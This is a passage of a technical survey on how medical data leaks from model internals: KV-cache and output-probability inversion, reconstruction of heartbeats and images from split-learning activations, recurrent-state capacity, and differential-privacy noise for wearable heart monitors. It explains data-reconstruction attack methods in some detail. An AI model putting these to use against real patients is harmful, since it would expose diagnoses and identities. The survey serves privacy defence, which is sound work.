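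So far, researchers have reliably recovered exact text from a single vector only when the text was short. But a recovered paraphrase of a patient's question can disclose her condition as clearly as her own words.

### Cached attention states

A language model uses the earlier tokens in a conversation to generate each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in each layer. The key helps determine how much weight that token gets, and the value carries the information the model then uses. These stored vectors are called the KV cache, which can take up gigabytes.

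Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that services almost always keep a model's key-value cache unencrypted, even when they encrypt the connection to the user. Some services that run models in protected hardware move the cache outside the protected memory to increase speed. A hospital that buys such a service should ask where the cache is kept.

Luo and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

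An attacker can sometimes recover a token from its attention key by reversing the calculation that produced the key. Apart from an adjustment for the token's position, the key is k = xW, where x is the input to the attention step and W is a matrix of weights. If W has an inverse, the attacker can compute x = kW⁻¹. In the first layer, x directly identifies the token, so recovery is almost perfect. In deeper layers, x combines information from several tokens, and the attack fails. Many newer models also use a W with no inverse.

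As in SipIt, the attacker tries tokens one at a time, but compares cached vectors instead of hidden states. The attacker accepts a candidate if its vector is much closer to the stolen vector than those of the other candidates in its batch. The cache from a single layer is enough. Attackers who can first observe the caches of known texts can set the threshold for a match more accurately.

An attacker can load the stolen cache into the model and add the instruction "Repeat the previous content". This attack needs the cache from every layer and recovers less of the wording, but it often reveals the gist.

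The table gives the results of matching with the more accurate threshold. The score measures the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model attacked | Weights the attacker has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model's | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A version with further training | The original Llama 3.1 8B's | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
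| Llama 2 7B | The first LLaMA 7B's | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An attacker who uses an unrelated model's weights can recover almost nothing, even when the two models have the same size and similar designs. But the company running the service usually has the right weights, so it can read a KV cache almost as if it were a transcript of the patient's messages.

### Output probabilities

Some services return the model's probabilities for the next token along with the reply. These also reveal a hidden state. The model multiplies its final hidden state h by a vector w_i for each token i and turns the results into probabilities p_i. For any two tokens i and j,

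log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation for h. If h has 4,096 numbers, anyone who knows the vectors can calculate it from 4,097 suitable probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker without the vectors can still obtain a scrambled version of h that contains the same information.

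One model was trained to reconstruct prompts from scrambled hidden states collected over up to 64 steps of a reply. It recovered 51% of test prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The figure for Llama 3 Instruct, with 32 steps, was 33%. Exact recovery from Llama 2 Chat fell to 13% on conversational prompts from a different source than the training data.

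Long prompts are hard to recover from a model's outputs, even with its weights. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) searched for the prompt that would produce the observed output scores for a single next token. Those scores determine one final hidden state, so the search also tests how much an attacker with the weights can recover from one vector. On a very small model trained on children's stories, they recovered 95.7% of similar texts of up to ten tokens. On a model with 3 billion weights, they recovered 42% of random five-token prompts and none of the random ten-token ones.

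They also tested the attack on 5,000 invented texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal details such as passwords and identity-card numbers. It recovered none of the texts exactly and less than 1% of the private tokens. By contrast, Fan and colleagues recovered more than nine in ten tokens from medical messages several times as long, because their attacker had a hidden state for every token.

A health service can reduce the leak from outputs by returning only the text of its reply. Using 25 tokens of output text and no scores, Skapars and colleagues recovered 3.6% of random prompts of up to ten tokens. The reply may still disclose the subject of the question. Advice about missed HIV medication, for example, can reveal a lot about the person who asked for it.

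## What can be recovered from representations of heart signals, scans and patient histories

A recovered heartbeat, unlike a recovered word, can be nearly right. It can also look quite wrong and still show the diagnosis. The evidence on medical signals therefore depends heavily on how each study measured the leak. Some of the studies never tried an attack.

### Heartbeats after two layers

*Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies split learning, the training version of split inference. The client, such as a hospital or a patient's device, runs the first layers and sends their output and the correct diagnosis to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, calculates the error and returns the gradient that the client needs to adjust its layers.

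The model was trained on half of a set of 26,490 heartbeats from MIT-BIH, a public database of irregular heart rhythms, and tested on the other half. It sorted the heartbeats into five types, such as normal and premature beats, with 98.9% accuracy whether or not it was split.

The client's part had two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a short filter along the signal and computes a weighted sum at each position:

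z_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 x_{i+1} + … + w_m x_{i+m−1}

With three weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the output is a slightly smoothed copy of the input. Each layer had 16 filters, so the server received 16 filtered versions, or channels, of every heartbeat. Abuadbba and colleagues compared these channels with the original signal in three ways:

- **Visual resemblance.** They plotted channels beside the original heartbeats. For all five types of beat, a channel closely resembled the original.
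- **Distance correlation.** This statistic runs from 0 for unrelated series to 1 for fully dependent ones. It checks whether points that differ a lot in one series also differ a lot in the other. Averaged over 10,000 heartbeats, the most revealing channel scored 0.89 after two layers and 0.86 after three.
- **Dynamic time warping.** This method stretches and squeezes the time axis to line up two series, then adds up the remaining differences. The series (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) differ by 10 in total when compared point by point, but their warped distance is 0 because they contain the same peak one step apart. The most revealing channel scored 2.70 after two layers and 2.98 after three, while the least revealing one scored more than 30 after three.

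High resemblance proves that a channel leaks, but a channel with low resemblance may still leak. Time warping would give an upside-down ECG a score very different from the original's, although anyone could flip it back. All three comparisons also use one channel at a time, whereas an attacker can combine all 16. Abuadbba and colleagues didn't train an attack that combines them.

One of the two countermeasures tested was to raise the number of layers on the client from two to eight. This lowered the highest distance correlation between a channel and the signal only from 0.89 to 0.69. Measured by dynamic time warping, the least revealing channels became up to 84 times less similar to the signal, but the most revealing ones became only about five times less similar, and an attacker can use those. The extra layers also lowered accuracy and gave the client more work, which split learning is supposed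 to reduce.

The other countermeasure added Laplace noise to the channels before sending them. At ε = 1 the noise hid the signal in every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%. That is better than the 23% from always guessing the same common type of beat, but too low for clinical use. The method's description also gives no limit on the channel values, so their sensitivity is unknown and this ε is better read as a noise setting than as a privacy guarantee.

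In *Split Without a Leak*, a later study using the same database, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) had the client encrypt the channels homomorphically and keep the diagnoses, which the 2020 design gave to the server. An earlier encrypted design did the same, but Nguyen and colleagues found that its server could still learn about the heartbeats from gradients the client sent during training. Their version prevented this leak, trained about six times as fast and needed almost 160 times less communication.

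### Rebuilding images

Researchers who study images have gone further and built the attacks. Like ActInv, which worked on text, these attacks search for an input x whose hidden state F(x) matches the observed one, h, but they also penalise unrealistic images. They minimise

distance(F(x), h) + λR(x)

Here R is the penalty and λ is its weight. The penalty matters most in deep layers, where many images, including meaningless ones, can produce almost the same hidden state. Two attacks from 2025 replace a simple penalty with an image generator, a model trained on many examples to produce realistic images.

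In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a public generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, their attack estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through the device's layers, and adjusts the picture so that the result better matches the stolen hidden state. They assumed the attacker has the device's weights, which is realistic because their main targets, CLIP and DINOv2, are public models that many products build on.

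The experiment used ten images each from MSCOCO (everyday scenes), FFHQ (faces) and ImageNet (objects). The table gives the structural similarity (1 means identical) between the original and reconstructed images for a 12-layer version of CLIP.

| Layers on the device | Best earlier attack | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| 6 | 0.860 | 0.903 |
| 9 | 0.668 | 0.797 |
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.674 |

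When the device ran all 12 layers, DRAG's reconstructions were still close in content to the original images, with a similarity of 0.93 out of 1 as measured with a separate image model. Earlier attacks mostly failed at the same layer, but their failure did not show that the images were protected.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, used a different type of generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which builds a picture through a series of blocks. The early blocks control the picture's overall features and the later ones its details. The attack first searches for the best input to the generator, then adjusts the intermediate values after each block in turn, keeping them close to their starting point so that the picture stays realistic.

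The table gives structural similarity for attacks on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, split at three depths.

| Images under attack | Generator's training images | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | Other CelebA faces | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| CelebA faces | FFHQ faces | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| CelebA faces, attacker without the weights | Other CelebA faces | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.393 |
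| CINIC-10 objects | CIFAR-10 objects | 0.362 | 0.256 | 0.162 |

The faces in the table were only 64 pixels wide. With 224-pixel faces from another dataset, FaceScrub, and a much deeper classifier, the scores fell from 0.795 at the early split to 0.631 at the late one.

Neither study tested medical scans, but both suggest that recovery would depend on how well the attacker's image generator fits them. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a generator trained only on bedrooms, DRAG's score at layer 12 fell from 0.674 to 0.396. With Stable Diffusion, DRAG also reconstructed aerial photographs. An attacker who wanted chest X-rays could train a generator on one of the large public collections.

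Similarity scores would be harder to interpret for scans. Chest X-rays look similar to one another, so a generator could produce a convincing one using little information from the hidden state. It might also smooth away a small nodule or invent one. A useful test would check whether a radiologist finds the same abnormalities in the original and the reconstruction.

The image attacks also show the limits of distance correlation as a measure of safety. NoPeek, a defence, trains a model to lower the distance correlation between its input and its hidden states. With NoPeek at its strongest setting and all 12 layers on the device, the best earlier attack scored 0.227 and DRAG, Lei and colleagues' attack, scored 0.447. Another defence, DISCO, removes some channels and sends the rest. It cut DRAG's score to 0.079, but the score rose to 0.456 when the researchers made DRAG ignore channels with unusually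 small values.

### Passing a hidden state between hospitals

Abuadbba and colleagues first wanted to split a recurrent model into early and late layers but found no efficient way to do so. In *FedSL*, Abedi and Khan (2020) split recurrent models along the time axis instead.

Suppose a patient has been in intensive care at two hospitals. The first hospital runs the recurrent model over its part of her record and sends the final hidden state to the second, which continues from there:

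h_{τ+1} = φ(W_split h_τ + W_x x_{τ+1})

Here τ is the last time step at the first hospital, x_{τ+1} is the first set of measurements at the second, the W's are weights and φ is a nonlinear function. The second hospital knows whether the patient survived, so it calculates the error and returns the gradient for h_τ. A central server then averages the weights from all the hospitals.

Abedi and Khan tested this on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays in the United States, using records from 13,277 patients with two admissions. Their recurrent model had 64 units and took 20 variables for each hour as input. It predicted death in hospital at least as well as a model trained on the pooled records.

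They describe the method as privacy-preserving because the hospitals don't share raw data, outcomes or the complete model. But in every round of their algorithm, the server sends all parts of the model to every participating hospital, so the second hospital has the weights it would need to attack the first hospital's hidden states. They didn't test such an attack, and they left differential privacy to future work.

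Patients visit different numbers of hospitals in different orders, so the system in *Split Learning on Segmented Healthcare Data* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first works out each patient's order of visits. The hospitals pass around a table with a row for each patient and a column for each month. The first hospital masks the table with random entries, each hospital flips the entries for its own patients' visits, and the first hospital then removes the mask.

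Hu and colleagues prove that a hospital receiving the masked table can't tell from it who visited the earlier hospitals, as long as the hospitals don't collude. However, every hospital then receives the unmasked table, which shows when each patient was treated at one of the hospitals. The central server also learns which hospitals each patient visited and in what order. Hu and colleagues consider this safe to reveal, but a cancer hospital on the list could disclose a diagnosis.

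The proof doesn't cover the hidden states. Hu and colleagues say that nonlinear operations make it "computationally infeasible" to reconstruct the original data from them. None of their three experiments tests this, and in their review of earlier work they say that someone can infer the original data from the activations in the 2020 ECG study. Nonlinearity is also weak evidence that reconstruction is infeasible, since attackers have recovered almost every word of medical messages from a transformer's layers, which are nonlinear too.

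### How much fits into 64 numbers

The size of a recurrent state is a better argument for its safety. Ten seconds of ECG, at 250 samples a second and 12 bits a sample, takes up 30,000 bits. A state of 64 numbers at 32 bits each holds at most 2,048 bits. There are 2^30,000 possible recordings but only 2^2,048 possible states, so on average 2^27,952 recordings share each state. No attacker who has only the state can tell those recordings apart.

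This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers reading text. Słowikowski and Majewski still described it as a result about transformers when they relied on it in 2026, and nobody appears to have published an extension to recurrent models. An extension may be possible for recurrent models that read text, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. It is impossible for signals with continuous values, even with unlimited precision, because any continuous function that turns 2,500 independent readings into 64 numbers must give some different recordings the same state.

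Most of those 2^30,000 recordings are random noise, however, and a real ECG is far more repetitive. At 72 beats a minute, ten seconds contain 12 heartbeats. Storing one typical beat as 100 points of 12 bits takes 1,200 bits, and storing the time of each beat takes another 144. This summary would show the rhythm and the usual shape of the beat, and it would easily fit into the state.

| Information | Bits |
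|---|---|
| Ten seconds of ECG, exactly | 30,000 |
| Capacity of 64 numbers | 2,048 |
| One typical beat and the times of 12 beats | 1,344 |
| Which of 8 billion people the patient is | 33 |
| Which of five types of heartbeat | 3 |

A person's identity could therefore be stored in little more than one of the 64 numbers. The table shows only what could fit, and what the state contains depends on training. But limiting the state's size can't rule out leaking a diagnosis or an identity.

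The limit also applies to each state separately. In FedSL, the first hospital sends a new version of the state each time the record is used in training, and the weights change slightly in between. If the record were used in all 100 rounds of the eICU experiment, the second hospital would receive 6,400 numbers about the same stay, or up to 204,800 bits.

Sharing consecutive states is riskier still, because the attacker can work out what changed between them. Take a very simple recurrent model that tracks heart rate with one number:

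h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + 0.1 x_t

If the state moves from 72 to 73.8 after one reading, that reading must have been (73.8 − 0.9 × 72)/0.1 = 90. If the attacker sees the state at 72 and then not again until two readings later, when it is 73.62, the readings could have been 90 then 72, 80 then 81, or many other pairs.

A real model needs a search instead of simple algebra, but the counting is similar. If the heart monitor in the earlier examples shared its state every second, the attacker would get 64 new numbers for every 50 pulse readings, which may well be enough to recover them. If it shared one state a minute, there would be 64 numbers for 3,000 readings. **How often a device shares its state can therefore matter as much as the size of the state.**

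### What a larger state keeps

Recurrent language models have much larger states, and researchers have measured how much these retain. Mamba is a family of such models built from state-space layers. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models to memorise key-value pairs of symbols and then return the value for a given key. In a medical record, "potassium" could be a key and "high" its value.

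They found that the state works like a compressed table. The model turns each key into a vector k and each value into a vector v, then adds their products together:

H = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + …

To look up the first value, it multiplies the table by k_1:

H k_1 = v_1 (k_1 · k_1) + v_2 (k_2 · k_1) + …

If the keys are almost at right angles to each other, k_2 · k_1 is close to zero and the result is close to v_1. Each additional pair adds a small error, and eventually the errors drown out the answer. Koren and colleagues derived an approximate probability of recalling a value correctly:

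p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

F is the number of pairs, V is the number of different symbols, and N and D are the table's dimensions. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With 1,024 symbols and a 64 by 64 table, the formula gives 99.97% for 16 pairs, 97% for 64 and 44% for 256. These predictions closely matched the results from trained models.

Doubling the number of pairs requires roughly doubling the size of the state, while increasing the number of possible symbols has much less effect. Koren and colleagues also proved that this requirement applies to every recurrent model with a fixed-size state. In off-the-shelf Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall also fell as the number of pairs rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

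The researchers also read the key-value pairs back out of the hidden state. Its numbers looked random, but multiplying them by matrices built from the model's weights produced a readable table of keys and values. This shows that compression alone doesn't hide the pairs from an attacker who has the weights, as long as the state isn't overfull. The experiment used a simplified Mamba and artificial symbols, so it doesn't show that anyone can read a hospital record from a full-size model.

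A hidden state can also lose information it has room to store. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two large Mamba-2 models a name to look up, followed by a phone book. The models needed to remember only one number, but their accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

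The cause was the gates, the values that control how much of each token the model writes into its state. Without the marker, the gates often failed to prioritize the right entry in time. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to its level with the marker. They also trained probes to find the answer in the state, in a version with professions instead of phone numbers. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the marker was there.

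A recurrent state may not forget old readings evenly. It tends to keep what the model has learned to treat as relevant, which in a health model includes signs of disease. A heart monitor's state might retain a brief run of irregular beats long after it has lost the normal beats around them.

### Diagnosis and identity

For some diagnoses, attribute inference is the product's intended function. In the 2020 ECG study, for example, the server was meant to classify heartbeats by type from the shared channels.

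An ECG can reveal its owner's identity, which the server doesn't need, because the shape of a heartbeat is fairly stable and differs between people. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Rahmani, 2025) tested this on recordings from 109 people, with an attacker who had only partial knowledge. The attack re-identified people with 85% accuracy. It missed 12.8% of the people known to the attacker and wrongly classified 15.6% of the unknown people as known.

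With those error rates, most matches would be wrong when the attacker knows few of the people in a dataset. Among 1,000 recordings, ten of which belong to people the attacker knows, the attack would correctly match about nine but also produce about 154 false matches, so at most one match in 19 would be right. The attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already knows that the target is in a small group, such as the patients of one clinic.

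Rahmani's attacker had ECG recordings, and there is less evidence on what hidden states reveal. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) says that earlier privacy research on body signals mostly studied re-identification from shared recordings, and that leakage from models is underexplored. Its experiments test membership inference, which reveals only whether a patient's data was used in training. This gap in the evidence matters more as developers release general-purpose models for ECG and pulse signals, such as Pulse-PPG and PaPaGei, whose embeddings other products can reuse. For patient histories, the probe that Tonekaboni and colleagues used for stigmatised conditions could be a template for similar tests of hidden states.

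Representations of heart signals could plausibly either keep or lose the information that identifies a patient. Training a model to detect atrial fibrillation in everyone somewhat favours ignoring differences between individuals. But the model relies on the timing and shape of the heartbeat, and the shape also identifies a person. Training also rarely penalises a model for keeping information it doesn't need.

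An attacker may not need a name or the model's weights to link a wearer's embeddings. If the embeddings resemble each other from night to night more than they resemble other people's, comparing them is enough. A manufacturer that stores each night's embedding under a new random code should assume that someone could join one wearer's nights into a single history, until a test on its own embeddings shows otherwise.

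## Adding differential privacy to a recurrent state

A recurrent state can contain a wearer's diagnosis and identity even when it is too small to store her heartbeats. To remove these facts one by one, a designer would have to think of everything an attacker might want to know. Differential privacy covers all such facts at once. The watch adds noise to the state, and the amount depends on how much the wearer's data can change it.

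### How far the data can move the state

The heart monitor updates its state once a second using h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is one second of pulse readings. Suppose the manufacturer has proved two things about f:

- Replacing x_t with any other second of readings moves h_t by at most b.
- When two copies of the model hold different states and receive the same readings, the distance between their states shrinks to at most r times its previous value, where r is below 1.

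Changing one second of readings changes the state by at most b immediately and by at most br^k after k seconds. With b = 0.1 and r = 0.9, this limit starts at 0.1 and falls below 0.001 after 44 seconds.

At event level, with one second as the event, the sensitivity of a single released state is b. The worst case is that the changed second was the latest one. If the watch releases every state, the change also shows up in all the later ones. Treated as one long list, the states move by at most

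√(b² + b²r² + b²r⁴ + …) = b/√(1 − r²)

At patient level, every second of the wearer's data may change, and the effects add up. A single state then moves by at most

b + br + br² + … = b/(1 − r)

Releasing n states at patient level multiplies this by √n.

The event-level formula is a special case of a result in control theory. In *Differentially Private Filtering* (2012), Le Ny and Pappas proved that a linear filter's sensitivity to one event is the length of its impulse response, the series of outputs that follows a single unit of input. In *Privacy-Preserving Nonlinear Observer Design Using Contraction Analysis* (2015), Le Ny extended the approach to contracting nonlinear systems, in which differences shrink over time. His examples estimate population statistics, such as the share of people with an infection, which is much easier than reporting on one patient.

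Clipping limits the patient-level sensitivity without using b or r. The watch shrinks any state longer than C to length C before releasing it. Two clipped states are farthest apart when both have length C and point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2C for any network.

### What the noise does to a diagnosis

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in each number must be 3.73 times the sensitivity. To see whether the state is still useful, suppose the server calculates a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, called a readout, and compares it with a cut-off. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the noise in the readout is the same size as the noise in each number.

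With b = 0.1 and r = 0.9, no two wearers' readouts can differ by more than 1. The last column of the table gives the server's accuracy in telling apart two wearers whose readouts differ by exactly 1, using one noisy state and a cut-off halfway between the two readouts.

| Release | Data protected | Sensitivity | Noise in each number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | One second | 0.1 | 0.37 | 91% |
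| Every state | One second | 0.23 | 0.86 | 72% |
| One state | All the wearer's data | 1 | 3.7 | 55% |
| 24 states | All the wearer's data | 4.9 | 18 | 51% |
| One state clipped to length 1 | All the wearer's data | 2 | 7.5 | 55% |

(Clipped readouts can differ by up to 2, which makes up for the extra noise.)

The event-level releases are usable. If the watch releases every state and the wearer's rhythm stays the same for a minute, the server can average 60 noisy readouts. This cuts the noise from 0.86 to 0.11, so the server will almost never confuse the two wearers. Releasing one state a minute needs noise of only 0.37 in each, because the effect of changing one second of data has almost vanished from the state by the next release.

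However, the server can detect atrial fibrillation from these states only because event-level noise doesn't hide a disorder that lasts for many seconds. **Noise of 0.37 gives ε = 1 for one second of data, but ε ≈ 14 for everything that one state reveals about the wearer.**

At patient level, the noise overwhelms the signal, and averaging doesn't help much. The mean of all 24 noisy states is as good as one state with noise of 3.7, which gives 55% again. Choosing a smaller b or r doesn't help either, because the sensitivity is the greatest possible distance between two wearers' states, and anything that reduces it also reduces the signal.

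No other way of adding noise would avoid this. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that, when δ = 0, a release that depends on one of two possible inputs carries no more information than a randomised yes-or-no answer that is true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this probability is 73%, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes it. So if half the wearers have atrial fibrillation, no server can be right about more than 73% of all wearers under patient-level privacy.

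A watch can reach that limit by making the diagnosis itself and sending a randomised yes or no. For 95% accuracy, the randomised answer needs ε = 2.9, assuming the watch's own diagnosis is always right. A noisy state needs an ε of about 19 for the same accuracy, even with the two most different wearers. It protects privacy less because it has to support every question the server might ask. If the server needs only one fact, the watch should work out that fact and send nothing else.

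### Why a network may not forget

The event-level figures depend on r, and most recurrent networks come with no guarantee that differences shrink. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a popular recurrent design, carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next, a cell state c and a hidden state h:

c_t = g_t c_{t−1} + i_t z_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The gates g, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and z lies between −1 and 1. The network calculates all four from h_{t−1} and x_t. The forget gate g controls how much of the old cell state the network keeps. If g stays at 0.999, a difference in the cell state takes almost 700 steps to halve.

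Differences can also grow. Suppose two copies of the network both have a cell value of 10, but their hidden states differ slightly, so the forget gate is 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. After one step, the cell values are about 5 and 6.

*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a review, points out that an LSTM's full internal state consists of both c and h. If the watch sends both so that a server can continue the calculation, the size of both must be limited. The numbers in h lie between −1 and 1, but those in c can grow by almost 1 at every step. The heart monitor's gated recurrent unit has no separate cell state, but its gates also depend on the previous state, so differences can grow there too.

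Experiments have given conflicting results on how often nearby states diverge in trained networks. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) describes an LSTM trained on text. With its input switched off, two nearby states stayed together at first and then diverged strongly. With real text as input, even states that started far apart came together within about 70 steps. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) reports no chaotic behaviour in trained LSTMs or simpler recurrent networks, with or without input.

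Neither result gives manufacturers a usable value of r. The researchers followed a sample of paths, but differential privacy needs a limit that holds for every pair of states and every possible input, including those caused by a loose sensor or a rare arrhythmia. Testing the heart monitor on ten thousand recordings wouldn't provide that limit either.

### Making a network forget

A manufacturer can build the limit into the training. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, give the rule for a simple recurrent network:

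h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

The tanh function never increases the distance between two numbers, so differences shrink if W does not stretch any vector. After each training step, the computer measures how much W stretches vectors in different directions and reduces any stretch factor above a chosen cap. A cap of 0.9 gives r = 0.9.

The input weights U determine b. If the watch scales each second's readings to a vector of length at most 1, any two inputs are at most 2 apart. Limiting U so that it stretches vectors by a factor of at most 0.05 then gives b = 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

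The rules for an LSTM are much stricter. Let G be the highest value the forget gate can reach. Miller and Hardt limit the sum of the absolute values in each row of weights on the previous hidden state. This sum must be below 1 − G for the input and output gates, below (1 − G)² for the forget gate, and at most (1 − G)/4 for z. With G = 0.9, the limits are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.025, so the hidden state hardly influences what the network does next.

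Even then, the rules limit the largest change in any single number, while the amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the straight-line distance between two states. For an LSTM with 64 cell values and 64 hidden values, that distance can be √128 (about 11) times the largest single change.

Miller and Hardt tested these limits on four tasks. The simple networks performed about as well with the limits as without them. The LSTM predicted music equally well either way, and its F1 score for labelling words in airline queries fell only from 95.1 to 94.6. It lost more on language modelling, where perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. None of the tasks used medical signals.

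They also proved that networks of this kind have no long-term memory. A heart monitor with r = 0.9 may be able to assess the rhythm over half a minute, but it can't retain information about a fainting episode from an hour ago. Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, say that earlier methods for ensuring stability greatly reduced what a network can represent. Their own design, which is contracting by construction, trained faster and performed better in their tests.

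A designer still needs to know the value of r, because Miller and Hardt call a network stable whenever r is below 1. At r = 0.999, the patient-level sensitivity is 1,000 times b.

### Clipping, and a calibration to avoid

If the manufacturer can't prove a value for r, it can clip the state. But the limit of 2C then applies at event level as well, because one changed second might have moved the state anywhere within the clipping range. With C = 1, hiding a single second requires noise of 7.5, compared with 0.37 for a network with proven limits.

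Clipping only the released copy does not change the watch's own calculation. Clipping inside the recurrence also bounds the saved state, but the manufacturer has to train the network with that clipping in place. In either case, the clipping bound C has to be fixed before the watch processes the wearer's data.

Differential privacy has to cover data that could have been in the batch as well as data that was. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Split Learning Framework for Smart Grid Load Forecasting* (2024) instead calculates the sensitivity from the batch of activations it's about to release. If the states in a batch of calm heart recordings all lay within 0.2 of each other, this method would add noise of about 0.75. If one of those patients had been in atrial fibrillation, with a state 2 away from the rest, hiding that difference would have taken noise of 7.5. The size of the noise would also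 have changed, and an attacker could notice that.

### Adding noise to the input

The watch can add noise to the pulse readings before the network sees them. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the same guarantee covers the state, the saved copy, the crash logs and the prediction. The raw readings need protection only until the watch has added the noise.

The drawback is that the network processes the noise along with the signal. Le Ny points out that passing noise through a nonlinear system can shift the result in one direction instead of just scattering it. Atrial fibrillation shows this well, because its main sign is an irregular gap between beats. Suppose the gaps in a healthy wearer's pulse typically change by 30 milliseconds from one beat to the next, and the watch adds noise of 50 milliseconds to each gap. Each change involves two noisy gaps, so the typical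 change appears to be

√(30² + 50² + 50²) ≈ 77 milliseconds

The noise makes a regular heartbeat look irregular. A server can correct for the average shift if it has the noise level the watch used, but individual results will still be noisy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Local differential privacy protection for wearable device data*, tested input noise on 600 real heart-rate readings from each of eight people. To save privacy budget, the simulated device kept only the main turning points of the heart-rate curve, divided ε equally among them and added Laplace noise to each. The server joined the noisy points with straight lines and averaged the curves from all the devices.

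Li and colleagues copied the eight people's data 125 times to simulate 1,000 devices. The table gives the average error in the mean heart rate at each moment.

| ε for the whole recording | Noise on every reading | Earlier turning-point method | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,091% | 31% | 13% |
| 1 | 1,098% | 14% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 519% | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Sending fewer points helps, but these are errors in a population average. If a device sends ten points from readings that span 40 beats per minute, standard Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 570 beats per minute at each point, which is too much to diagnose one wearer from the curve. The study also didn't pass the noisy data to a recurrent model.

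The privacy guarantee is doubtful as well. The method multiplies the noise at each point by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the private reading, which roughly halves the noise on average. It also sets the scale from the highest and lowest readings in the data and sends the times of the turning points to the server without noise. A method with a sound guarantee would probably have larger errors at the same ε.

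### Adding noise to the released copy or inside the loop

If the watch adds noise only to the copy it sends, its own state and the alerts it gives the wearer stay exact. Alternatively, it can add noise at every update and carry the noisy state forward, so that no exact state exists between updates.

Noise inside the loop might seem certain to build up, but old noise fades at the same rate as old data. Take a linear recurrence, where u_t is the input after weighting:

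h_t = r h_{t−1} + u_t

To protect one second of data across all the released copies, the watch adds noise n_t to each copy. The noise must have a standard deviation of 3.73 × b/√(1 − r²), which is 0.86 for the heart monitor.

With noise inside the loop, the recurrence becomes

h_t = r h_{t−1} + u_t + n_t

An attacker who sees every noisy state can subtract r h_{t−1} from h_t, which leaves u_t + n_t. A changed second affects this difference only once, by at most b. The noise at each step can therefore be 3.73 × b, or 0.37. It builds up over time to

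3.73b × √(1 + r² + r⁴ + …) = 3.73b/√(1 − r²)

which is 0.86 again. **At event level, a linear recurrence ends up with the same noise in each state either way.** Adding noise inside this loop is also the same as adding it to the weighted input, and Le Ny and Pappas likewise found equal errors for Gaussian noise at a filter's input and at its output. With Laplace noise, the input was always the better place.

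For a nonlinear network with a proven r, the same reasoning shows that noise added inside the loop builds up to at most this level on average. But the watch's own alerts then rely on the noisy state, so the manufacturer has to train the network to handle the noise.

Adding noise to the released copy suits a product whose server needs a state only occasionally and whose memory is well protected. A heart monitor that sends one state a minute needs noise of 0.37 with this method, compared with 0.86 if the noise is added inside the loop. The larger amount is justified if other people may read the watch's memory, for example through crash logs or backups. Adding noise to the input is the best choice when the manufacturer can't control the software that handles the data afterwards, or wants only population averages.

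### When someone can read the saved state

Computer scientists call a method pan-private if its guarantee still holds when someone sees its internal memory. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, by Dwork, Naor and colleagues, introduced the idea for organisations such as hospitals that might face pressure to use data for new purposes, or a subpoena for it. Noise inside the loop gives the heart monitor this property at event level, but it doesn't protect the one second of raw readings that the watch is processing when someone looks at its memory.

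A memory that never fades is much harder to protect. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues studied a running count, such as the number of flu reports that a website has received so far. A watch could keep a similar count of the seconds that contain an irregular beat:

h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t

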